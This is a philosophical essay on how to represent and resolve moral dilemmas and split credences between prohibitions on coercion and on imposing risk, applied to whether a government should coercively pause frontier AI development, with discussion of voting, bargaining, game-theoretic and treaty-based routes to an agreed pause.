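Suppose a risk of death and an act of coercion are too different to compare, so that pausing is neither better nor worse than continuing, and the two are not equally good. If an option is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both options are forbidden.

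Brown thinks this is the wrong test. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You could complain if you learned that Stonehenge was more impressive. But if the two cannot be compared, he has kept his promise, because no sight in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral. By this reasoning, an option is permissible if no other option is better. A finite list always contains at least one such option, even if the ranking has gaps. Here, both the pause and Continuing would be permissible.

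Suikkanen himself objects that gaps produce too many dilemmas. You promise to meet a friend at a café, and then a demon tells you that if you go, your friend will suffer 20 years of excruciating pain. If keeping promises and preventing harm were never comparable, you would do wrong by staying at home. Similarly, if coercion and risk were never comparable, a government would do wrong by making one engineer wait an hour, even if that removed a 5% risk of extinction.

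Most people would find that absurd, but someone who accepts both absolute prohibitions has to agree with it, since her theory forbids coercing even one engineer. Gaps in the ranking cause her trouble in other cases. If a government must coerce either 100,000 people or 50,000, the options are easy to compare, and the ranking permits the smaller pause, which her theory forbids. If it must fund either a museum or a choir, and their value cannot be compared, the ranking forbids both, though neither breaks a prohibition. She could fix this by declaring options incomparable only when all of them break a prohibition. But then she would have to treat two pauses that differ only in size as incomparable, and her only reason for doing so would be to produce the dilemma.

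### Setting a minimum standard

Satisficing theories permit any option that is good enough, even when a better one is available. Suikkanen instead forbids any option that is not good enough, including the best one. If the standard is that nobody suffers a violation, both Continuing and the pause fail it. Barrington's filter works in much the same way and also removes both options.

Suikkanen objects to this with a case in which someone has tricked you into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you keep pressing, five billion people will die. Both results may fall below the standard, yet almost everyone thinks you may let go, and indeed must. Lowering the standard does not solve the problem, because we can always imagine another case with one option just below the new standard and the other far below it.

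A strict absolutist may accept this result too, if her theory absolutely forbids breaking people's arms. A fixed standard of no violations therefore matches her theory better than gaps do, and it correctly forbids both the larger and the smaller pause. But the ranking no longer helps to decide what is permissible, because we can't apply the standard until we know which acts break a prohibition, and by then we already know which acts are permissible.

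The standard can also be relative, so that the best option is permissible only if it is, for example, 15% better than the next best. This forbids you to buy any chocolate bar when several are about equally good. It also still permits one of the options in the worked case, because the pause is far enough ahead if we count the people wronged, and Continuing is far enough ahead if we count violations.

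Suikkanen considers letting the standard vary from case to case. This could produce any pattern of dilemmas we wanted, but he sees no other reason to accept it.

### Using one ranking for each prohibition

Someone whose theory contains two prohibitions might naturally rank the options separately under each and permit an option only if it comes first, or ties for first, on both rankings. Pausing imposes less risk and continuing involves less coercion, so neither option meets this condition and both are forbidden.

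Suikkanen objects that dual rankings can make almost every choice a dilemma. If each ranking reflects what is good for a particular person, buying one brand of soap is better for its maker and worse for a rival, so you may not buy either. Rankings based on the two prohibitions avoid this, but they still go wrong, and how they go wrong depends on how we rank risk:

| How we rank imposed risk | Example | Verdict of the two rankings | Verdict of the theory |
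|---|---|---|---|
| By the amount of risk | Continuing has a one-in-a-billion risk and the pause has none | Both forbidden | Continuing permitted, because its risk is below the threshold |
| By whether the risk exceeds the threshold | The threshold is 0.5%, Continuing has a 5% risk and the pause has a 1% risk | Continuing permitted, because it ties on risk and wins on coercion | Both forbidden |

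Dual rankings also fail to forbid every option when the options are equally bad in every respect. Suikkanen's example is a mother forced to choose which of her children will die. The outcomes are equally bad for her and equally bad for the world, so they tie on any ordinary ranking, which permits her to choose either. Likewise, if a government had to close one of two identical laboratories by force, the ranking would permit it to close either.

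Suikkanen also considers a more refined version, in which we rank the options at several exchange rates between the two values and permit only an option that comes first at all of them. If we count expected people wronged, the pause beats Continuing unless coercing a person is more than 3,200 times as bad as killing one. If the reasonable rates run from 1 to 10,000, neither option comes first at every rate, so both are forbidden. But if the risk under Continuing were 50%, the pause would come first at every rate up to 39,200, so it would be permissible. An absolute ban on coercion would still forbid the pause at that higher risk. The verdict also depends on which rates are reasonable, and Suikkanen suspects that we would have to decide this by consulting our intuitions about dilemmas.

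### Letting the ranking depend on the choice

The fourth strategy, which Suikkanen calls normative variance, comes from the philosopher Douglas Portmore. It lets the ranking change according to what the agent does. Suppose that only the preferences of people who actually exist count, and that a couple want a child who would strongly prefer never to have existed. The couple then do wrong whether or not they have the child. If they have the child, the child's preference counts and outweighs theirs, so it would have been better not to. If they don't, only their own preferences count, so it would have been better to have the child.

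In most dilemmas, however, the same people exist with the same preferences whatever the agent does. The eight billion people now alive have their views about risk and freedom before the government decides, so the ranking would be the same whichever option it chose.

We could make the ranking change with the government's choice by counting only the complaints of people whom the government actually wrongs. If it pauses, the researchers it coerces can complain that continuing would have left them free. If it continues, the people exposed to a 5% risk can complain that a pause would have made them safer. Whichever option the government chooses then looks worse than the other. But this method ignores the people whom the other choice would have wronged, and it is hard to think of a reason to ignore them except to make both choices wrong. Suikkanen similarly argues that anyone who defends a kind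 of value that depends on the agent's action must explain what that value is and why we should care about it.

### Adding an option that nobody can choose

The proof shows that at least one option on the list is permissible, but not that anyone can carry it out. The last strategy therefore adds impossible options to the list. David would keep both his promises if he could call both his wife and his friend at exactly 5 p.m. Once we add this impossible option, it ranks first, and everything he can actually do is forbidden.

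Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that ranking impossible options above the available ones is the best way to consequentialize theories with dilemmas, and that the other approaches philosophers have advocated are inadequate. Talbot also thinks that formal ethics must represent degrees of wrongness and contrary-to-duty obligations, as well as whether an act is wrong or permissible. Contrary-to-duty obligations apply when someone is going to break a rule anyway. For example, a man should not drive drunk, but if he does, he should at least drive slowly.

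For AI, the natural option to add is safe development that coerces nobody. In the worked case no government can achieve this, because it has only two options. But we can still score it:

| | Expected people wronged | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe development without coercion (impossible) | 0 | 0 |
| Coercive pause | 80.1 million | 1.01 |
| Continuing | 400 million | 0.05 |

The impossible option comes first in both columns, so both real options are forbidden. Their scores still differ, so one is less wrong than the other, but which one depends on whether we count people or violations. Adding the impossible option does not help us decide which to count, and any method that ranked the two real options before will rank them in the same order now.

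The change helps the infinite-disvalue model less. The impossible option scores 0 and both real options score −∞, so the model now forbids both but still cannot rank them. A lexical ranking can forbid both and rank them, while keeping the prohibitions absolute.

Degrees of wrongness also give a better account of Lee-Stronach's Russian roulette case. If we add the impossible option of not firing, we can say that playing with five bullets is less wrong than playing with six without having to call it permissible.

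Contrary-to-duty obligations would apply in the same way to a government that was going to pause despite the ban on coercion. It ought not to coerce anyone, but if it does, it should coerce as few people as it can, for no longer than necessary. If it is going to continue instead, it should choose the safest available form of Continuing. These obligations do not make either option permissible.

### Which impossible options count

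It can make sense to evaluate an option nobody has. Even Brown, who rejects dilemmas, includes in his proof choices that no one could ever face, such as whether never to have existed, and he thinks we can make some sense of asking whether such a choice would be wrong. Safe development without coercion is easier to evaluate, because we can describe a world in which researchers had learned to control powerful AI and every company had willingly used their methods. It would be harder to evaluate if the prohibitions contradicted each other, because the imaginary option would then involve both doing something and not doing it.

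A more serious objection, from Suikkanen, is that counting impossible options would make every choice a dilemma. Building a hospital does less good than curing every disease overnight, so if a government's options include the overnight cure, building the hospital is wrong.

One way to limit the list is to include an impossible option only if the agent is to blame for making it impossible. This works for someone who recklessly makes two conflicting promises, and perhaps for a company that helped start the AI race. But it leaves out the mother who has to choose between her children, and a leader who took office after the race began. Their situations would no longer count as dilemmas, even if they are dilemmas under the theory we are trying to represent.

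A better limit for an absolutist is to add only one option, obeying every prohibition, and to compare it with the real options on prohibitions alone. Choosing a hospital or a school breaks no prohibition, so both tie with the added option and remain permissible. When every real option breaks a prohibition, the added option beats them all, so none is permissible. This produces dilemmas in exactly the cases where the theory implies them, without blaming the agent or consulting our intuitions about particular cases.

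Adding an impossible option to the ranking gives the same verdicts as a minimum standard of no violations. The prohibitions alone determine those verdicts, and the added option only puts them in the form of a ranking. Whether this is a problem depends on what the ranking is for. A leader who already has good reasons to accept both prohibitions, and who wants a ranking only to compare risks, doesn't need independent support for the added option.

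Suikkanen thinks the lack of independent support may count against dilemmas for someone who isn't sure they exist. Suppose, as Dreier believes, that two theories with the same verdicts are one theory written in different ways. If a theory can be written as a ranking only by adding assumptions nobody would otherwise make, that is some reason to doubt the theory. But if theories can agree on every verdict and still differ in their explanations, as Portmore holds, a flaw in the ranking need not be a flaw in the original theory. An opponent of coercion who appeals to researchers' right to run their own lives can then ignore the problem, since she never claimed that coercion was wrong because of its rank.

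Another objection appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". When a single option is best, a maximising rule normally requires it, so the government would be obliged to develop AI safely without coercing anyone, which it cannot do. Someone who accepts dilemmas but keeps the principle, as Bernard Williams did, would reject that obligation. She could use the impossible option only as a standard for judging the others, without ever requiring anyone to choose it, and both real options would still be forbidden.

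How wrong the real options appear also depends on how we describe the impossible one. If the impossible option carries no risk and we count people wronged, Continuing falls short of it by about five times as much as the pause does. If even the safest imaginable development would carry a 0.5% risk, the impossible option would have 40 million expected deaths. The pause would then fall short by 40.1 million and Continuing by 360 million, about nine times as much. Continuing still ranks below the pause, but a claim that it is "five times as wrong" depends on an imaginary benchmark.

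A government also should not choose an option just because it looks most like the impossible one, safe and voluntary development. Continuing looks more like that option than a pause does, because the laboratories stay open and nobody forces anyone to stop. But continuing also carries a 5% chance that everyone dies, so the pause is much closer to safe, voluntary development in the number of people wronged.

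## Choosing when credence is split between the two prohibitions

The leader in the worked case has a credence of 0.40 in the no-imposed-risk view, 0.35 in the no-coercion view and 0.25 in the welfare view. Adding up the views' scores works badly if violations are infinitely bad, as Baker argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024). She can avoid adding scores by following a single view, or by treating the views as voters or as parties to a negotiation.

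### Following the most probable view

Some philosophers would have the leader hedge, giving weight to every view she finds plausible, while others would have her act on the view she finds most probable (Tarsney 2017, *Rationality and Moral Risk*). The second policy is called My Favourite Theory. She finds the no-imposed-risk view most probable, so under this policy she should pause, provided the risk threshold is between 1% and 5%. The policy doesn't require her to compare imposed risk with coercion.

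The policy ignores 60% of her credence, though, and a small shift can reverse its verdict. If she moved 0.03 of her credence from the no-imposed-risk view to the no-coercion view, she would have to let development continue.

The result also depends on how the leader counts views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If that person divides utilitarianism into ten equally plausible versions, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite theory. The leader can do this by accident, because the no-imposed-risk view comes with different thresholds. Suppose she gives 0.20 to a version with a 2% threshold and 0.20 to one with a 4% threshold. The no-coercion view is now her favourite, at 0.35, so she must choose Continuing, which both versions of the no-imposed-risk view forbid.

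The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in a suggestion MacAskill and colleagues discuss, groups theories that can be compared with one another and follows the group with the most credence. This puts the two thresholds back in the same group. But if imposed risk and coercion are also comparable, the two prohibitions form one group with a credence of 0.75, and she has to add up scores within it.

### Voting on two options

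In a credence-weighted vote, each option's score is the leader's total credence in the views that favour it. Continuing wins by 0.60 to 0.40 if the welfare view favours it, and the pause wins by 0.65 to 0.35 if the welfare view favours the pause. The welfare view therefore decides the vote, even though she trusts it least, because neither prohibition has half of her credence. On Bostrom's figures, the welfare view switches sides when the pause delays superintelligence by about five years, so the result could depend on whether she expects a delay of four years or six.

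A slightly different rule, My Favourite Option, chooses the option most likely to be permissible. The two rules can select different options because a view that forbids both can still count in favour of the lesser violation under the earlier rule, but not under My Favourite Option. The table gives the leader's credence that each option is permissible, assuming the welfare view permits only the option it ranks higher.

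| Risk threshold | If the welfare view favours the pause | If the welfare view favours Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Continuing 0.35, pause 0.25 | Continuing 0.60, pause 0 |
| From 1% to just under 5% | Continuing 0.35, pause 0.65 | Continuing 0.60, pause 0.40 |
| 5% or higher | Continuing 0.75, pause 0.65 | Continuing 1.00, pause 0.40 |

The pause comes out ahead in only one of the six cases.

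*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes ranking options by their median score instead of their average. To find an option's median, she orders its scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at which she has covered half of her credence. With a threshold of 2%, continuing gets a terrible score from 0.40 of her credence and the pause gets one from 0.35. Both medians therefore fall on the welfare view's score, however terrible the other scores are. This avoids fanaticism, but unless at least half of her credence goes to views that forbid an option, a prohibition can affect that option's median only by changing which other score is in the middle.

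### Adding an agreed slowdown

Both rules so far depend only on which option each view ranks first or permits, a limitation that matters more when a compromise is available. Suppose the leader could also choose an agreed slowdown that leaves a 3% risk of extinction. It coerces nobody because every developer accepts it, though whether developers would accept one is a separate question. The Borda rule assigns points by place in a ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

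| View | Credence | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-imposed-risk view | 0.40 | Pause | Slowdown | Continuing |
| No-coercion view | 0.35 | Slowdown | Continuing | Pause |
| Welfare view | 0.25 | Continuing | Slowdown | Pause |

Multiplying the points by the credences gives:

Slowdown: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35

Continuing: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

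Pause: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.80

The slowdown wins easily, although only the no-coercion view puts it first. My Favourite Theory would still choose the pause, which finishes last.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the Borda rule with the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him, a mob will riot and kill several people. She can convict him, acquit him or order a retrial. A form of utilitarianism, in which she has 35% credence, ranks conviction first and the retrial second. Common-sense morality, at 34%, ranks the retrial first and conviction last. A deontological theory, at 31%, ranks acquittal first and the retrial second. If she followed the theory she finds most probable, utilitarianism, she would convict an innocent man. Under the Borda rule, she would order the retrial, which all three theories rank first or second.

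The slowdown also beats each rival in a two-way vote, by 0.60 to 0.40 against the pause and by 0.75 to 0.25 against Continuing. Many voting theorists consider that the best test of a winner. MacAskill and colleagues do not rely on it because, under any rule that always elects such a winner, but not under the Borda rule, becoming more confident in a view can change the result to one which that view considers worse.

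If the risk threshold is 2%, however, the slowdown violates the no-imposed-risk view, in which the leader has the most credence. The slowdown gets one point under that view only because a 3% risk is less bad than a 5% risk. It respects both prohibitions only if the threshold is above 3%.

### Where the rankings come from

A prohibition need not rank every option. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that the Ten Commandments neither score nor rank options. A strict no-coercion view likewise gives no reason to rank the slowdown above Continuing, since neither coerces anyone. The ranking in the example must come from something else, such as a preference for less risk when no coercion is involved.

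The welfare view's ranking is also open to dispute. The slowdown prevents 160 million expected deaths compared with Continuing, so on Bostrom's figures Continuing is better only if the slowdown delays superintelligence by more than about two and a half years. The table shows the results when these rankings change, with tied options sharing their points.

| Change to the rankings | Slowdown | Continuing | Pause |
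|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The welfare view reverses its order | 1.35 | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| The no-coercion view ties the slowdown with Continuing | 1.175 | 1.025 | 0.80 |
| Both of these changes | 1.175 | 0.525 | 1.30 |
| Each prohibition only separates permitted from forbidden options, with a 2% risk threshold | 0.975 | 1.225 | 0.80 |

The last row is the most troubling. With a 2% threshold, one prohibition forbids both the slowdown and Continuing, and the other permits both. Neither prohibition ranks one option above the other, so the welfare view breaks the tie in favor of Continuing. The slowdown therefore succeeds only if the no-imposed-risk view counts some forbidden risks as worse than others.

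Makins would let the leader supply the missing numbers herself by asking how much she would want each option if a given view were true. Even when imagining that the no-imposed-risk view was true, most people would still prefer a 3% risk to a 5% risk. The slowdown therefore ranks ahead again, but the ranking now reflects the leader's desires as well as the view's prohibitions.

### Splitting and removing options

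The Borda rule's choice can also change when one option is listed as two. This weakness is clearest when the welfare view favours the pause and the slowdown leads by only 1.35 to 1.30. Suppose the developers could sign their slowdown agreement in Geneva or Singapore, and an official lists these as separate options. With four options, the places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The pause now scores 1.95 and each slowdown scores 1.85, so a leader who follows the rule will choose the pause and coerce 100,000 people.

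MacAskill and colleagues answer this objection by giving each option a size. An option's score under a view is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus that of the options ranked above it. If the three original options each have a size of one third, the two signings get one sixth each, and the slowdown wins again.

But the sizes can decide the result. In this example, the slowdown beats the pause only if Continuing takes up more than 30% of the total. If the leader gave Continuing 25%, because she saw many ways to pause or slow down but few ways to continue, the pause would win. It is hard to see what would make any one of these figures correct.

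Under the original rankings, the slowdown wins however the options are split. But splitting the slowdown in two moves the pause from third place to second, which would matter to a leader who planned to fall back on the runner-up if the agreement collapsed.

Removing a losing option can also change the winner. When the welfare view favours the pause, the slowdown wins and Continuing comes last by a long way. If Congress then ruled out Continuing, the pause would beat the slowdown by 0.65 to 0.35. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their rule has this property and are unsure how serious it is. Ranking every conceivable option, including ones nobody is considering, would avoid the problem, but nobody could work out the scores.

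### A parliament of moral views

Voting rules take the options and rankings as fixed, but real legislators make deals. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. He called this a kind of metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct. In Newberry and Ord's more definite version, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before each votes for one option. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This protects minorities, because a group with 40% of the seats has something to bargain with even when the other 60% are united.

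The leader's parliament might have 100 delegates, with 40 for the no-imposed-risk view, 35 for the no-coercion view and 25 for the welfare view. If the only options are the pause and Continuing, and the welfare delegates join the no-coercion delegates in favouring Continuing, a draw weighted by votes gives the pause a 40% chance. Extinction risk is 1% under the pause and 5% under Continuing, so the overall risk is 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 5%, or 3.4%. Someone who strictly opposes imposing risks above 2% could therefore object to holding the draw at all.

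The 40 delegates may do better by refusing the slowdown, even though it looks like an obvious deal. If everyone votes for their own first choice, the pause gets 40 votes, the slowdown 35 and Continuing 25, and the overall risk is 2.7%, compared with 3% under the slowdown. The no-coercion delegates could respond by threatening to vote for Continuing unless the others accept the slowdown. Carrying out the threat would raise the risk to 3.4%, but these delegates would give up little, since Continuing coerces nobody. Whether the leader slows down could therefore depend on whether her imaginary parliament allows threats.

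Trading votes across issues would help more if the delegates for each view cared about different issues. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing dinner and has a 20% credence in a view that forbids eating pork under any circumstances. Delegates who care only about pork can offer their votes on everything else in exchange for keeping it off the menu. Delegates for the two prohibitions in the worked case cannot make this trade, because they disagree about the one thing neither side can give up.

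### What each view gets if talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and keep the negotiation. They use a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. For each view *i*, let *u*ᵢ be the value it gives an option, *d*ᵢ the value of what it gets if talks fail, and *p*ᵢ the leader's credence in it. The solution is the option with the largest product

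(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)^*p*₃,

provided that no view does worse than it would if talks failed. The options include lotteries. The result is the same whatever units a view uses, so the leader does not have to compare a death with an act of coercion.

She has to decide what would happen if the views failed to agree. Since they are not really negotiating, no fact settles this, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities. One is that each view would get its worst option. On that assumption, if the pause and Continuing are the only options and the welfare view favours Continuing, the solution is a lottery with a 40% chance of a pause, as in the parliament.

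When the slowdown is added as a third option, it beats the lottery. Suppose each view's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The slowdown scores 0.5 on both the no-imposed-risk view and the welfare view, and 1 on the no-coercion view, where Continuing also scores 1. The slowdown's product is 0.5^0.40 × 1^0.35 × 0.5^0.25, or about 0.64, compared with about 0.51 for the lottery. No other mixture of the three options beats the slowdown.

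If talks fail, the default could also be to do nothing, which for a government means Continuing. The welfare view ranks Continuing highest, so it gains nothing from any deal and blocks the slowdown, despite having only a quarter of the leader's credence. If a coercive pause were already in force, the no-imposed-risk view could block every alternative in the same way.

Failure could also mean drawing a view at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and taking the option that view favors. The slowdown would then be unacceptable on the no-imposed-risk view, for the same reason that its delegates rejected it. A lottery with an 85% chance of the slowdown and a 15% chance of the pause would match the random draw's 2.7% risk and cut the chance of coercion from 40% to 15%.

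All of this assumes that the no-imposed-risk view ranks options by their degree of risk. If only whether the risk is above 2% matters on that view, the slowdown scores 0, the same as Continuing. The slowdown's product is then zero, and when failure to agree means the worst option for each view, the solution is again the lottery between pausing and Continuing. The method also assumes that every view satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. A view that puts a prohibition ahead of welfare violates one of them, so the leader can include it only by leaving welfare out of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

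*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) considers a version in which each theory gets a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in it, and the theories then bargain. This suits a donor, who can split her money between two charities. A leader could divide a research budget the same way, but she cannot spare 40% of humanity from a risk that everyone shares.

### Choosing a set of options

Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, think that methods which judge options one at a time miss something. Suppose Sue has received $30,000 and is 99% sure that she may spend it as she likes. She has a 1% credence in Peter Singer's view, on which keeping any of it would be a minor wrong. Giving it all away is the only option that both views permit, so a rule that minimised her expected wrongdoing would require her to do so. But on the view she is almost sure of, she may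 give the money away but should not be required to.

They therefore score sets of options. Under each view, a set's score is the average score of its options, minus a penalty if the set is too restrictive by that view's standards. The leader multiplies each score by her credence in that view, adds the results, and may choose any option in the set with the highest total. In their example, a theory with 0.40 credence scores option A at 0, B at −1 and C at −20. A second theory, with 0.60 credence, permits all three options but penalizes restricting the choice, so the set containing only A scores −10, the set of A and B scores −2, and the full set scores 0. The totals are −6 for A alone, −1.4 for A and B, and −2.8 for all three, so she may choose either A or B.

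This freedom does not help the leader much, because neither prohibition is about how many choices a government has. The no-coercion view protects the developers' freedom, not hers. With nothing to subtract, the method picks the options with the least expected wrongness. If every violation has the same large but finite penalty and the risk threshold is 2%, the method picks the pause, since she has less credence in the ban on coercion than in the ban on imposed risk. If the threshold is 4%, it picks the slowdown, which breaks neither ban. If violations are infinitely bad and the threshold is 2%, every set of options scores minus infinity, so they all tie.

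MacAskill and colleagues find the proposal unclear and doubt that one theory should treat another's demandingness as morally bad. They also think demandingness should affect only how much credence a theory deserves, and that considering it again when making the choice counts it twice. Barry and Tomlin reply with the case of a professor who thinks three students deserve to share a prize and none deserves to win it alone. If another professor nominates only one of them, giving her the whole prize because both professors nominated her would misrepresent the first professor's opinion.

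### Whether an absolute prohibition can be outvoted

Under each of these methods, the leader can end up breaking a prohibition she takes seriously. When she votes to pause, it may be because she doubts that coercion is always wrong, not because she thinks the benefits outweigh it. This is a reply to those who hold the prohibition and might object that an "absolute" prohibition can't be outweighed.

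Barry and Tomlin accept an even stronger conclusion. In their example, Sue can kill one person to save ten, mildly harm one person to save eight, or let all ten drown. One of her two theories requires the killing and considers letting the ten drown gravely wrong. The other requires letting them drown and considers the killing gravely wrong. Both consider the mild harm a minor wrong. Barry and Tomlin think she should choose the mild harm, even though she is certain it is wrong. They distinguish what is permissible given a person's moral beliefs from what is permissible according to the true morality. By the same reasoning, the leader could choose reasonably and still do something absolutely forbidden.

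Absolutists do not usually let doubt excuse so much. With a threshold of 10%, nobody may shoot a skier who has a 35% chance of being innocent. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral doubts should count in the same way as factual ones. Their example is Sophie, who is sure that she must not eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

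If that is right, the leader's credence of 0.35 that the pause is absolutely wrong should worry an absolutist as much as a 35% chance that the skier is innocent. A 10% limit on the chance of breaking an absolute prohibition would rule out both the pause and Continuing, and a 2% limit would rule out the slowdown too. She would then have no permitted option, even though each view on its own permits one. To let her vote, an absolutist has to accept a much higher limit for moral doubts than for factual ones, or explain why the two differ.

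Another problem is that delegates in an imaginary parliament can trade away a researcher's freedom or everyone's safety without the consent of the researcher or the eight billion people at risk.

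## Finding an option that breaks neither prohibition

A leader who dislikes every option on a fixed list can look for one outside it. One example is the agreed slowdown that won the Borda count. This slowdown breaks neither prohibition if the threshold is 3% or higher.

A full pause would be permissible under any risk threshold of 1% or higher if every developer accepted it and it left only a 1% risk. The open questions are whether developers would ever agree to stop and how much risk would remain if they did.

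### When governments would choose to pause

The usual objection to an agreed pause is that the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In one model, two states each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states, but there is no such risk if the winner paused.

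Winning safely is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A catastrophe costs *C*, which can be more than 1. A joint pause is stable, meaning that neither state gains by breaking it alone, if for each state

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing.

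Suppose the states are equal (*q* = 0.5), the winner takes everything, and *B* is 1.5, as in one of the paper's scenarios. The right-hand side is then about 1.6, so each state will keep to a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would surely put the ratio higher.

But a state whose rival is already racing will pause only if *C* is at least 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the result depends on whether the states trust each other. If *C* is below 1.6, both race.

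If the states are unequal and one has a 95% chance of winning, that state will pause at almost any value of *C*, even if the other races. The weaker state will join it only if *C* is at least 3.9, because racing is its only chance to catch up.

A smaller winner's advantage makes agreement easier. With *W* at 0.7, the figure for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. But Trump believes the winner's advantage is large. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

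Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications. Real states choose more than once, more than two may compete, and each contains politicians and companies with their own aims. They expect extra competitors to leave less room for a pause. Their 15% estimate covers catastrophes in general, including a permanent loss of human control, and they note that median forecasts for extinction alone are often about 5%. Using 5% in their formula raises the figure for equal states from 1.6 to 2.9.

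They also argue that governments see a loss of control as increasingly costly, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new state institutes for AI safety. This is fairly weak evidence, because a government can set up an institute and keep racing. The model depends on how a government weighs a catastrophe against victory.

If the model is right, two governments could agree to pause out of self-interest, without either coercing the other. That agreement would not mean their developers had consented, and the model does not include developers. The model also provides no evidence about how much danger remains during a pause, because it assumes none does. In the worked case, even a coercive pause leaves a 1% danger.

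### How an agreed pause ends

An agreement also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when members should relax one. It assumes that China and the NATO countries accept a limit on training computation, while some weaker countries stay outside. It reviews earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them defines when its purpose has been met and the whole treaty lapses. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

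Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The governments would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse.

A government could also withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

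The withdrawal clause fits the no-coercion view much better than the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which a country that left could still face force. But the clause also makes the pause fragile. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

How fragile an agreed pause has to be depends on what consent requires. If every state must keep agreeing throughout, the pause lasts only until the first one leaves. If signing once is enough, the other states may hold a signatory to its promise, just as the tennis club may suspend a member who no longer likes the rules. Most people think promises work in the second way, and the no-coercion view can accept this, at least for a state whose people also agreed.

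On the no-imposed-risk view, the end of the agreement is harder to justify than its beginning. When governments relax the limits, they again endanger eight billion people who are not parties to the treaty, which is permissible without their consent only if the risk has fallen below the threshold. Finke discusses a condition close to such a test, in which a council of experts would estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. But governments might disagree with the council, or refuse to join an agreement that gave it so much power. And if the limits lapse after five years with the danger unresolved, the agreement will only have postponed the violation.

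There is some risk in the meantime too, since models can keep improving under a limit on computation.

### Agreement among companies

Companies could agree to stop without waiting for a treaty, but no company can halt its rivals' work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) starts from this problem but does not ask anyone to slow down. It calls on every frontier developer to answer three questions publicly: who inside the company can stop a dangerous decision, who outside it can check, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the results.

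The proposal starts with publishing the answers, which one company can do alone. Its second step is a contract that puts an independent supervisor, paid from a shared fund, inside each company. The supervisor could block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. Companies would also decide in advance which checks on one generation of models they must finish before starting the next.

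A contract like this could make a future halt consensual. Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, and a broker who joined on those terms cannot complain that the exchange has coerced him. Likewise, if a company freely signed the contract, a supervisor who later blocked its training run would be enforcing terms the company had accepted, even if its executives now objected.

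Developers who never signed the contract could carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that their supervisor does not fit models with public weights (the numbers that make a model work), because there is no company to put the supervisor in. Their third step is a law, which they think the arrangement needs to last. But a law would also bind companies that had refused the contract, so that step would violate the no-coercion view.

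The remaining risk depends on when a supervisor would actually say no. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as one rule adopted by one party. This makes starting small seem sensible, but it doesn't show how often small starts grow into strong enough safeguards, because most of the failures have been forgotten.

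A company might prefer to make its consent to a pause conditional. Hassabis has said he would advocate a pause if the others followed. He and his rivals could each sign a pledge that took effect only when every frontier developer had signed, so that no developer would risk stopping alone or have to stop against its will.

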